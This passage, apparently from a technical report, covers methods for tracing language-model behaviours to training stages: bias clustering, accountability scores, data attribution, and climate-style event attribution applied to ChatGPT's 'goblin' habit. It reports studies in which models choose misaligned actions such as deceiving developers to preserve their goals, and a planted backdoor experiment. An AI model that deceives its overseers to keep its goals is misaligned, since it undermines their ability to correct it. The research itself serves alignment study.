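where a is its average distance to the other models in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The table gives averages for vectors of 32 bias scores and for more detailed vectors of 6,000 scores on individual scenarios. The last column is for a separate set of models based on Llama 2 and Mistral.

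| Grouping | 32 biases | 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Found by an algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model fits better in every column, and two other measures of cluster quality give the same result. With the scenario scores, the algorithm recovered the base models with only two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction data adjust them only slightly.

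The scores by base model are statistically significant but low. On the 32 biases, two models with the same base were on average only 11% closer than two with different bases, and two with the same instruction data were only 4% closer than two with different data. Most of the distance between two models therefore comes from something other than the base or the instruction data, and much of it is probably run-to-run noise.

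On belief bias, one of the individual biases tested, the OLMo models averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while the T5 models averaged 0.08 and 0.10. Changing the base model moved the score by about 0.3, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for changing the fine-tuning data.

For the halo effect, in which one good trait colours the judgement of everything else, replacing Flan with Tulu-2 raised the score by 0.19 in OLMo but lowered it by 0.10 in T5. The interaction is 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.07 estimated from the spread between seeds. Its p-value of roughly 0.002 would be convincing for a bias chosen in advance, but it just misses the threshold of 0.0016 that Holm's correction sets for the smallest of 32 p-values. The effect of instruction data may well depend on the base model, but three seeds are too few to show this for a bias chosen after seeing the results.

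### Pretraining or something else about the base model

OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in much more than their pretraining data. T5 is larger and has separate parts for processing the input and generating the output, whereas OLMo uses a single network for both. OLMo was also fine-tuned for about 5,500 steps and T5 for 16,000. The experiment can show that something about the base model or the way it was fine-tuned matters, but not that the pretraining data was the cause. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining the same architecture on two different datasets, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

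The Llama 2 and Mistral models partly address this objection, because both base models have about 7 billion parameters and a similar architecture. Outside groups had fine-tuned six versions of them on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The result was the same, but the experiment was not controlled, because one group had made all three Mistral models and two other groups had made the Llama models. A difference between the groups' methods would therefore look like a difference between base models. With only six models, even a perfect separation would have a p-value of 0.10.

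Another objection is that the researchers fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by training only small added matrices but restricts how the model can change. They also used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tuned models' gains on a test of knowledge, but reproduced the biases less well. Full fine-tuning on Flan had raised T5's belief bias score from −0.03 to 0.50, while the three LoRA versions scored 0.09, 0.11 and 0.11. The LoRA versions therefore reproduced only about a quarter of the change that full fine-tuning had caused.

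The original T5 is a single run, so part of this gap could be chance, but the three LoRA versions are so close together that chance is unlikely to explain most of it. The experiment probably understates how much instruction data can change a bias. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had full fine-tuning, which suggests, with the reservations above, that the base model still matters more without LoRA.

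The comparison also depends on the datasets, and neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was designed to change these biases. A dataset full of anchored estimates might have had a much larger effect. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation could change a model's stances substantially when the paired answers differed in stance. The study supports the narrower conclusion that, when comparing two ordinary instruction datasets, the choice of base model predicts a model's biases better than the choice of dataset does.

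### Adding documents early or late

A developer can also keep the same data but change when the model trains on them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The researchers added the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, during midtraining only, or in a short extra stage after midtraining. They then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO.

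In the test, the model chooses between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on questions whose scenarios the documents also covered.

| Documents added | Good conduct, before post-training | Good conduct, after | Bad conduct, before post-training | Bad conduct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
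| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| After midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Before post-training, documents introduced later in training had larger effects in both directions, but this order did not hold afterwards. Of the three models trained on documents about good conduct, the one trained on them throughout then had the lowest rate, and the one trained on them only in midtraining had the highest. The model trained on documents about bad conduct throughout went from 6 points above the baseline before post-training to 8 points below it afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The post-trained models ranked in the same order on questions that no document had covered.

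The results from the final models don't support adding such documents as late as possible, though a developer who had tested only the base models would naturally have advised it. A stage's effect should therefore be measured at the end of the whole recipe, as its definition requires.

However, each recipe was run only once, and the published error bars cover variation between prompts, not seeds. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 8.3 points for the difference to be significant. The large drop from the baseline after documents about good conduct would easily exceed that threshold. The 2-point gap between adding them throughout and adding them at the end would be well below it, and the 8-point drop after documents about bad conduct would be just below it.

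A second series of models provides a partial replication. For these, the researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of the ordinary pretraining data before adding the documents about good conduct. After post-training, the rates were 15.6% with documents throughout, 20.4% with midtraining only and 11.9% with the extra stage. Midtraining only was again the least effective, but this time the extra stage did better than adding documents throughout, so the evidence that adding them throughout works best is weak.

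The experiment also changed more than the timing of the documents. Models given documents throughout were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the others were trained on 500 million. The documents made up about 1% of the data in midtraining but half of it in the extra stage. The extra stage also raised the learning rate after midtraining had reduced it to zero, and the baseline had no equivalent stage with neutral data. The strong effect of late documents on the base models could therefore come from their concentration or the raised learning rate as well as from their timing.

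A better-controlled test would use the same number of documents, in the same proportion, at each point, and give the baseline the same amount of extra training. A complete run cost about $35,000, but repeating only the extra stage and SFT would take about 1% as many tokens. Running that branch with several seeds would have been affordable, though it would not have measured the noise from pretraining.

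### Fine-tuning that overrides midtraining

Baines and colleagues crossed midtraining with fine-tuning to find out when the effect of midtraining survives. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and can follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. Midtraining used documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, or unrelated documents. After general instruction tuning, the models trained on 8,192 example assignments.

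In the ambiguous version of these examples, the charter and the profit motive always favour the same crew, so they can't teach the model which one to follow. In another version, 164 of the examples, or 2%, show the assistant choosing a cheaper crew than the one the charter favours. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter when it conflicted with the profit motive. The model had been midtrained on 190 million tokens.

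| Fine-tuning examples | Unrelated midtraining | Charter midtraining | Effect of the charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 37% | 90% | 53 points |
| 2% favour profit | 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

The effect of midtraining ranges from 53 points to none, depending on the next stage. The interaction between the first two rows is −45 points. The charter documents multiplied the odds of following the charter by about 15 in the first row and by 3 in the second, so the limited room for change in rates near zero doesn't fully explain the interaction.

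Itzhak and colleagues found instead that the earlier stage mattered more, but they used general instruction data (Flan and Tulu-2), whereas the 164 examples demonstrated exactly the choice that the test measured. Which stage matters more depends on what each one contains, so experiments of this kind can't establish a general claim such as "pretraining shapes values more than fine-tuning".

The charter-trained models with and without the 2% of profit examples knew the charter equally well and were about equally likely to endorse following rules over profit in conversation, so a developer who tested only what the models said would have found almost no effect of those examples. The training method also mattered. When the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with RL on a Gemma 4 model, without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points.

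Baines and colleagues ran most combinations once. They repeated the fine-tuning with several seeds for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and they plot the results without giving a standard deviation. Because these repeats started from midtrained checkpoints, they measure noise from fine-tuning but not from midtraining.

The control models allow a rough estimate of both. For each of the two larger sizes of Gemma 3, the researchers trained four controls on different amounts of unrelated text, which should have little effect on the choice of crew. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter controls followed the charter in 18% to 29% of cases, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The 27-billion-parameter controls ranged from 26% to 43%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points and no steady trend with the amount of text. After fine-tuning with 2% profit examples, the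 standard deviations were only about 1 and 3 points. Ambiguous examples leave the choice open, so chance may have more influence on what the model learns from them.

If GLM-4.5-Air were as noisy as the larger Gemma model, the interaction would have a standard error of √(8² + 8² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 12 points, so the estimate of −45 points would still be nearly four standard errors from zero. Smaller results are less certain. The researchers also tested rules that appeared in the charter documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Charter midtraining raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With a standard deviation of 8 points, chance alone would often produce a difference of about 11 points, like Gemma's, between two single runs.

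## Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Measuring an early stage's effect by retraining is often too expensive. If the original run was recorded in enough detail, a developer can try to calculate the effect instead. They take the change the stage made to the weights, trace how the rest of training altered that change, and estimate how the result affects the final model's behaviour. This method has worked fairly well on small models, but it can also give convincing wrong answers.

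### The accountability score

The best-developed method for whole stages is the accountability score of Zhang and colleagues. They define a stage's effect by comparing the real training run with a counterfactual run that skips the stage's updates, and the score estimates this effect without carrying out the second run.

The calculation tracks the velocity as well as the weights. The velocity is a running total of past gradients that many training algorithms use to smooth their updates, so a skipped step also affects the updates that follow. For weights θ and velocity v, step k of training is

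vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ + Gₖ + λθₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖvₖ₊₁

Here Gₖ is the gradient of the training error on that step's batch, ηₖ is the learning rate, μ is the share of the old velocity that carries over, and λ sets the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

**The initial difference.** Without step t, the weights and velocity would have stayed as they were. The difference that the step made is therefore

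wₜ₊₁ = (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, vₜ₊₁ − vₜ)

This part is exact and comes straight from the training record.

**Propagation.** The real run and the counterfactual run then train on the same batches from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ slightly too. The Hessian Hₖ, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, describes how the gradient changes with the weights. To a first approximation, each later step multiplies the difference by a matrix:

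wₖ₊₁ = Mₖwₖ

Mₖ = [I − ηₖ(Hₖ + λI), −ηₖμI; Hₖ + λI, μI]

The top row gives the new difference in weights and the bottom row the new difference in velocity.

**Projection onto a behaviour.** Let E be the difference in weights that remains at the end of training, and let γ be a measure of the behaviour. The estimated effect is

score = ∇γ(θ_final)ᵀE

The gradient ∇γ gives the change in the measure γ for a small change in each weight. It exists only if γ varies smoothly with the weights, so the developer of model B would use the log-probability of an agreeing reply instead of counting agreements. E doesn't depend on the behaviour, so once it is known, each further entry of the behaviour vector needs only one more gradient and one dot product.

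In an invented example, a model has a single weight, and one step of SFT raises it by 0.5. Five more training steps follow, with a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 2, and no momentum or weight decay. Each of these multiplies the difference between the weight with and without the SFT step by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, which leaves a difference of 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.164. If the log-probability of agreeing rises by 3 per unit of weight, the score is 3 × 0.164 ≈ 0.49, so the SFT step made agreement about 1.6 times as probable. With a curvature of −2, the later steps would have increased the difference to 1.24.

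### From one step to a whole stage

For a stage with many steps, Zhang and colleagues add up the scores of the individual steps. The sum can badly underestimate a long stage's effect, because each score describes the effect of skipping that step while keeping all the others.

Adding up the effects of skipping each training step on its own can greatly underestimate a stage's effect. Suppose a stage moves a weight from 1 towards 0, and each of its 50 steps removes a tenth of the remaining distance. The weight ends at about 0.005, so the stage changed it by about −0.995. Skipping any one step would have left the weight only about 0.0006 higher, because the other 49 steps would still have moved it almost all the way to 0. Each step's measured effect is therefore about −0.0006, and the 50 effects add up to about −0.03, or 3% of the true change. Similarly, if either of two stages alone is enough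 to produce a behaviour, skipping just one leaves the behaviour in place, so both stages appear to have no effect.

The proof of the method's error bound uses a different calculation that avoids this problem. It adds up the stage's updates without propagating them through the rest of the stage, then propagates the total through later training. The total is the difference between the checkpoints before and after the stage, including their velocities. In the example, this gives exactly −0.995. The two calculations nearly agree for a short stage with small updates, but a developer studying a complete SFT stage should use the one from the proof.

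### Why early stages are hardest

Propagation treats the curvature along the real run as if it also applied to the counterfactual run. The further apart the two runs drift, the worse this approximation becomes. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

|true effect − score| ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛR)

- D is the sum of the sizes of the initial differences over the stage's steps.
- R is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training.
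- η is the highest learning rate.
- Λ describes how unstable training is, meaning how quickly two nearby runs can separate.
- L combines how fast the curvature changes with how sharply the behaviour responds to the weights. It also grows in proportion to R.

Doubling the size of a stage's updates quadruples the bound. The number of training steps after the stage matters even more because it appears in the exponent. With ηΛ = 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 when 1,000 steps remain and about 22,000 when 5,000 remain. Pretraining has very large updates and is followed by the most training, so the bound guarantees almost nothing there. This fits the extreme sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found early in training.

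The actual error may be far below the bound. Nobody knows L and Λ for a real language model, so a developer can't turn the bound into a confidence interval. It is more useful for judging where the score can be trusted, which is mainly in late stages with low learning rates.

### Tests against retraining

Zhang and colleagues compared their score with real retraining on three tasks, each with three training stages. A ResNet-18 image model learned to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A Gemma 3 language model learned to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, with stages covering religion, race and gender in turn. A DenseNet-121 image model learned to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

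For each stage, they retrained the model without that stage and calculated the correlation between the estimated and actual effects over a set of test examples. They also adapted an earlier method, DVEmb, which traces the influence of single training examples and assumes a training algorithm without momentum.

| Task | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Accountability score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
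| CelebA | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments | Accountability score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CivilComments | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | Accountability score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The accountability score did better in eight of the nine comparisons, though often only slightly. On CelebA, accuracy improves with later stages, as the error bound suggests. The X-ray results don't follow this pattern, since the last stage has the lowest correlation even though no training comes after it. Only the final layer of the X-ray models was trained, which keeps training stable and may explain why the first stage did so well. Adding up single-step effects may have contributed to the poor result for the last stage.

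These correlations show whether the score identifies which test examples a stage affected most, but not whether it gets the size of the effect right. If a stage raised the log-probability of agreement by 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and the score gave 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was ten times too small. A developer who wants to know how many points of B's extra agreement came from SFT also needs the scale to be right.

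In another experiment, the researchers divided a training run into ten stages and used the score to find those that taught the model to rely on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when judging hair colour. On CelebA, retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.11, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.09, both in the direction predicted by the score.

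The score was less useful when the cause was spread across many batches. The researchers planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding training images with a trigger pattern and a false label. When some batches contained only poisoned images and the others only clean ones, the scores clearly separated the two. When every batch contained a mixture, the scores no longer distinguished the batches well. The researchers recommend scoring individual examples in such cases. In a language model, a slight preference for agreeable answers throughout a dataset would probably be just as hard to locate within its stage.

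### Larger models and other training algorithms

All of these models and datasets were small. To measure how much compute the method needs, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, using LoRA with at most 788,000 trained values. Their estimates had a correlation of at least 0.87 with the results of retraining in all nine settings, but the stage they estimated was only 20 steps long. They describe use on large models as an open question.

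The formulas above are for gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch affects estimates of the effect of leaving a single example out of one training step. The table gives the correlations between these estimates and the results of retraining for models trained with AdamW.

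| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The corrected formula roughly doubled most of these correlations, and lower learning rates also helped, as the error bound implies. But at the higher learning rate, even the corrected formula predicted the effects poorly in a one-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues also derived a quantity that indicates, without retraining, which estimates are likely to be worst. On small image models, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89. They have not tested their methods on larger language models or on RL.

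Software is a smaller obstacle. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods for scoring single examples on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four processors. This shows that the gradients are practical to compute at that scale, but not that estimates of a whole stage's effect would be accurate.

### What the developer has to record

Computing the accountability score requires the weights and the training algorithm's state at every step, the order of the batches, and the learning rate, momentum and weight decay throughout. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weights and AdamW's two running averages for each weight take up about 384 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Saving them at each of 1,000 steps would take 384 terabytes.

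The matrices are an even larger problem because Mₖ has twice as many rows and columns as the model has weights, which makes it too big to store for a large model. Zhang and colleagues suggest handling each layer separately, or only some of the layers. This saves memory but ignores how a change in one layer affects the training of another.

A developer who saved only occasional checkpoints can use a rougher method. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) divide training into a few segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Six checkpoints were enough for most of their experiments. They also trained image classifiers in two stages and estimated how removing data from the first stage would affect the final model. Their method performed strongly against alternatives that pooled the data from both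 stages. The largest model in the study had about 120 million parameters.

For a handful of stages, retraining can take less time than calculating the score. With three equally long stages and a checkpoint after each, skipping the first means rerunning two stages, skipping the second means rerunning one, and skipping the third means only loading a checkpoint, which adds up to one complete training run. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, recording the run and calculating the scores added about 1.6 times the original training time. The score becomes worthwhile when there are many candidate stages, since testing ten equal ones by retraining would take 4.5 complete runs.

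### One fixed run, or the spread over runs

*MAGIC*, the method by Ilyas and Engstrom that fixes all the random choices in training, calculates the effect of data on one particular model. It gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and treats the model's final behaviour f as a function of all these weights. For a new list of weights w,

f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1)ᵀ(w − 1)

where 1 stands for the list with every weight equal to 1. Setting an example's weight to 0 removes it. To obtain the gradient ∇f, the method goes through the training run backwards and calculates exactly how each example's weight affected the result. It doesn't need to store every step, because it can recompute missing states from a few saved ones.

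The predictions are accurate for small changes. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image model and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned with LoRA. On Gemma, existing methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the formula is linear and the true response is not. Removing a whole stage is a far larger change, because it sets the weight of every training example in that stage to zero.

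The method also requires that small changes in the data weights have smooth effects, and many standard training recipes need adjusting to meet this condition. Each backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training and covers one measure of behaviour. However, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, note that this measure can be any weighted sum of others, so the average log-probability of agreement over 1,000 false claims would need only one pass. They used such sums to approximate many separate results from fewer passes, testing this on models of up to 92 million parameters.

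To study how results vary across training runs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead train several models with different seeds. They estimate how each would have turned out without certain examples, then compare the predicted results with and without those examples. The comparison can use the average, the variance, or a distance that reflects any change in the distribution's shape.

In a simple curve-fitting task, the example that most affected the average prediction was different from the one that most changed the distribution of predictions. Removing the latter barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. In a test on handwritten digits, the method correctly identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance. Both tests used very small models, but the same calculation could in principle show whether B's new conversations had made the results of its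 recipe less predictable.

The distributional approach also changes how to judge an attribution method. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the results so little that run-to-run noise hides the effect. If a method's prediction doesn't match a single retrained model, the cause may therefore be noise rather than a bad method, and it takes many retrained models to tell which. Skipping a whole stage usually has a larger effect, so fewer runs may be enough.

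An engineer who needs only the average effect can repeat a single-run method such as MAGIC over several seeds and average the results.

### When a score ignores the behaviour

A score can look accurate for reasons unrelated to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. BehaviorTrace, a set of tests that Nautiyal released in October 2026, shows how easily this happens. It uses the experiment described earlier, in which RL with a bonus reward taught a small model to respond to one nonsense word with another. Only answers from the first 200 of 1,000 steps could earn the bonus, so the answers that taught the behaviour are known. Retraining in a closely matched setup had confirmed that such answers caused the behaviour.

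Nautiyal then used several standard methods to rank the training answers by how closely their gradients matched the gradient for producing the second word. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked them by gradient size alone, without reference to any behaviour. The table shows what percentage of the top-ranked answers had earned the bonus, counting as many top answers as there were bonus answers.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
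|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| Size of the gradient only | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The targeted methods did four to five times better than chance, but the control also did more than four times better than chance and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. Without the control, the targeted methods would have looked successful.

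In this kind of RL, the model writes four answers to each prompt, and the update depends on how their rewards differ. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The bonus created differences, so steps with bonus answers tended to have large gradients. The methods had therefore identified the steps in which the model learned something, regardless of what it learned. Among the early steps that changed the model, all the methods performed at about chance.

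Part of that failure was unavoidable, because every answer in a step shared one recorded gradient. Nautiyal therefore calculated separate gradients for new answers from a saved checkpoint, and tested whether they could distinguish answers that contained the word from those that didn't. At first, the probability the model assigned to each answer worked at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the targeted method was right in 49%, 62% and 63% of pairwise comparisons on the three seeds, where guessing gives 50%. On a fresh set of answers from the second seed's model, the 62% fell to 53%, so a single run could have suggested either that the method works or that it does little better than guessing.

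One result held on all three seeds. The gradient for the nonsense word matched the behaviour's gradient, provided that the latter was taken at places where the word occurred in real answers. When the gradient is taken over a whole answer, the other words obscure this match. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole answers, at least for a behaviour that consists of a single word.

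### Checking a score before relying on it

BehaviorTrace tested scores for individual answers, not the accountability score, but the same mistake is possible with stages. A stage with a high learning rate moves the weights a long way and may have a large estimated effect on almost every behaviour. If SFT scores highest for agreement with false claims, the developer should check whether it also scores highest for emoji use and arithmetic, and whether ranking the stages by how far they moved the weights gives the same order. If so, the score provides little information about agreement in particular.

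Zhang and colleagues checked such a score by training a network on handwritten digits without any 4s, then inserting a single 4 at one step. That step had a large positive score for recognising other 4s, a slightly negative score for 9s, which look similar, and a score near zero for 2s. A score based only on the size of the update could not have produced this pattern. For a language model, the developer could train in a harmless habit at one stage and test whether that stage gets a high score for the habit.

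The last stage provides another check that takes almost no extra compute, because its true effect is the change between the last two checkpoints. The developer of model B can calculate the score for RL and compare its size and direction with the measured change over that stage. If the score is badly wrong, it should not be trusted for earlier stages. If it is right, the next test is to retrain without preference optimisation, using several seeds, and see whether the score predicted the average change. The estimate for midtraining, where retraining takes the most compute, would be worth much only if the score passed both tests.

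## Tracing a rare behaviour in a released model

Suppose a user sends the developer of model B one conversation in which B agreed with a false claim, and asks whether the new training was to blame. Model A also agreed with false claims, only less often, so it might have given the same answer. Climate scientists face this kind of question after a severe flood or heatwave. Their usual answer, known as event attribution, compares two probabilities. If P₁ is the probability of the event with the suspected cause present, and P₀ is its probability without that cause, then

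attributable fraction = 1 − P₀ / P₁

For the false claims, P₁ is 0.18 and P₀ is 0.12, so the attributable fraction is 0.33. If the gap between the models is larger than run-to-run noise, a third of B's agreements are beyond what A's training would have produced.

### The 2003 heatwave

The summer of 2003 was probably Europe's hottest since at least 1500. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) called it "an ill-posed question" whether outside influences had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such weather might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate. They asked instead how much human activity had raised the risk.

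Stott and colleagues defined the event as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average across a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean. Only the summer of 2003 had passed that threshold since records began in 1851. According to the IPCC's 2007 report, they first used a detection and attribution analysis to show that human influence had probably warmed the region's summers. They then used a climate model to estimate how often a summer would pass the threshold with and without that influence. The average estimate of the attributable fraction was 0.75, which means a fourfold increase in risk. Because the estimates varied widely, they concluded more cautiously, with over 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

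A small shift in an average can make extremes much more common. If summer temperatures follow a normal distribution and the average rises by half a standard deviation, a summer at least three standard deviations above the old average becomes 4.6 times as likely. Rare behaviours in a language model could become more common in the same way while its ordinary test scores hardly change.

### A class of events and a single event

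The attributable fraction describes what *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* calls a "class of events", here all summers above the threshold, including 2003. Suppose simulations of many centuries produce 100 such summers with human influence and 25 without it. We cannot tell from these totals whether the summer of 2003 was one of the 25 that would have occurred anyway. The IPCC's 2007 report concluded that outside influences can change the probability of an extreme event, but that one cannot attribute an individual event to them.

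Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, think this is sometimes too cautious. They distinguish two probabilities. The probability of necessary causation is the chance that an event that occurred would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficient causation is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event in a case where both were absent. If someone fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away, the shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury but very unlikely to be sufficient.

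The attributable fraction equals the probability of necessary causation if nothing influences both the event and the presence of the cause, and if the cause never prevents an event that would otherwise have occurred. If only the first condition holds, the fraction is a lower bound on that probability. For the 2003 heatwave, Hannart and colleagues chose illustrative figures of one such summer in 125 years with human influence and one in 1,250 without it. The probability of sufficient causation is then 0.007, and the probability of necessary causation is 0.9, which does not prove that emissions caused this particular heatwave.

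The second condition is doubtful for language models, because new training may remove a behaviour from some conversations while adding it to others. If B agreed with all 120 claims that A agreed with, 60 of B's 180 agreements are new, or a third. If B agreed with only 70 of those claims, 110 of its agreements are new, or 61%. A developer can check this by comparing the two models' answers claim by claim, although some differences will come from sampling and the training seed.

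The result also depends on how one defines the event. Suppose a release raises the rate of an odd word from 1 in 1,000 responses to 2.75 in 1,000. The attributable fraction for a response containing the word is 0.64. But for a user who reads 2,000 responses, the chance of seeing the word at least once rises from 86% to 99.6%, so the attributable fraction for that event is only 0.13.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

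OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a real habit of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

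If nothing else had changed, these increases would give attributable fractions of

goblin: 1 − 1/2.75 ≈ 0.64

gremlin: 1 − 1/1.52 ≈ 0.34

for the release as a whole. The calculation treats the increases as changes in the rate per response, since growth in traffic would otherwise explain part of them. It also assumes that users were asking for the same things as before. OpenAI notes that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, in which case the earlier rate was already too high and the fraction understates the difference from an unaffected model.

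Some mentions are appropriate. If 60 of every 100 earlier mentions came from conversations about fantasy games, and the number of fantasy-game mentions stayed the same, then out-of-place mentions rose from 40 to 215, and their attributable fraction would be 0.81.

This first step detected only a difference between the released systems. ChatGPT has so many users that sampling noise was probably negligible, but another run of the same recipe might have produced a different rate. For a rare word, it makes sense to measure this variation between runs as a ratio. By the earlier rule for comparing two single runs, a 2.75-fold increase is significant only if the standard deviation between runs corresponds to a factor below about 1.44. Nobody outside the company knows whether it does. In Nautiyal's small experiments, the rate of a rewarded nonsense word varied from 40% to 100% between runs of the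 same recipe.

### Where the mentions were concentrated

The company did not find the first increase especially alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". A second analysis found that the habit was especially common among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. This setting added a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

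Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. If they had mentioned goblins as rarely as the rest, total mentions would have been about 66% lower.

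These figures narrow the search for a cause by showing where the behaviour occurred, but they don't establish the cause. Users choose their own personality setting, and people who like fantasy games may be more likely to choose Nerdy. Hannart and colleagues illustrate the problem with a barometer, whose falling needle predicts rain even though pushing the needle down wouldn't make it rain.

Comparing model versions makes the users' tastes a less likely explanation. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports the company's figures for how much mentions changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 under each personality. The last column is calculated from those figures.

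| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 0.97 |
| Quirky | +737% | 0.88 |
| Friendly | +265% | 0.73 |
| Default | +64% | 0.39 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | None |

Mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and 1.64-fold under the default, so the ratio of Nerdy to default mentions grew about 24-fold. If most other responses followed the default, GPT-5.2's Nerdy responses contained only about three times as many mentions as its other responses. A fondness for fantasy among Nerdy users would have affected both versions. Unless the users or the prompt changed a great deal between versions, something in training must have changed how the model responded to the Nerdy prompt.

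### The reward and its spread

The researchers then looked for that change in the training. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers produced during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

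This is evidence of cause because training with a reward that favours answers with goblins will tend to produce more of them. Comparing answers to the same task also rules out differences between tasks as an explanation. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, and goblins may just be common in playful answers, but the model could have learned the habit either way.

The 76.2% figure alone is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers picked out this reward for standing out from others. The figure requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each of those 21 were a coin toss, a result at least that high would occur 1.3% of the time. But among ten rewards with no real preference, the chance that at least one would do as well is about 12%. More datasets or a large difference in scores would make the evidence stronger.

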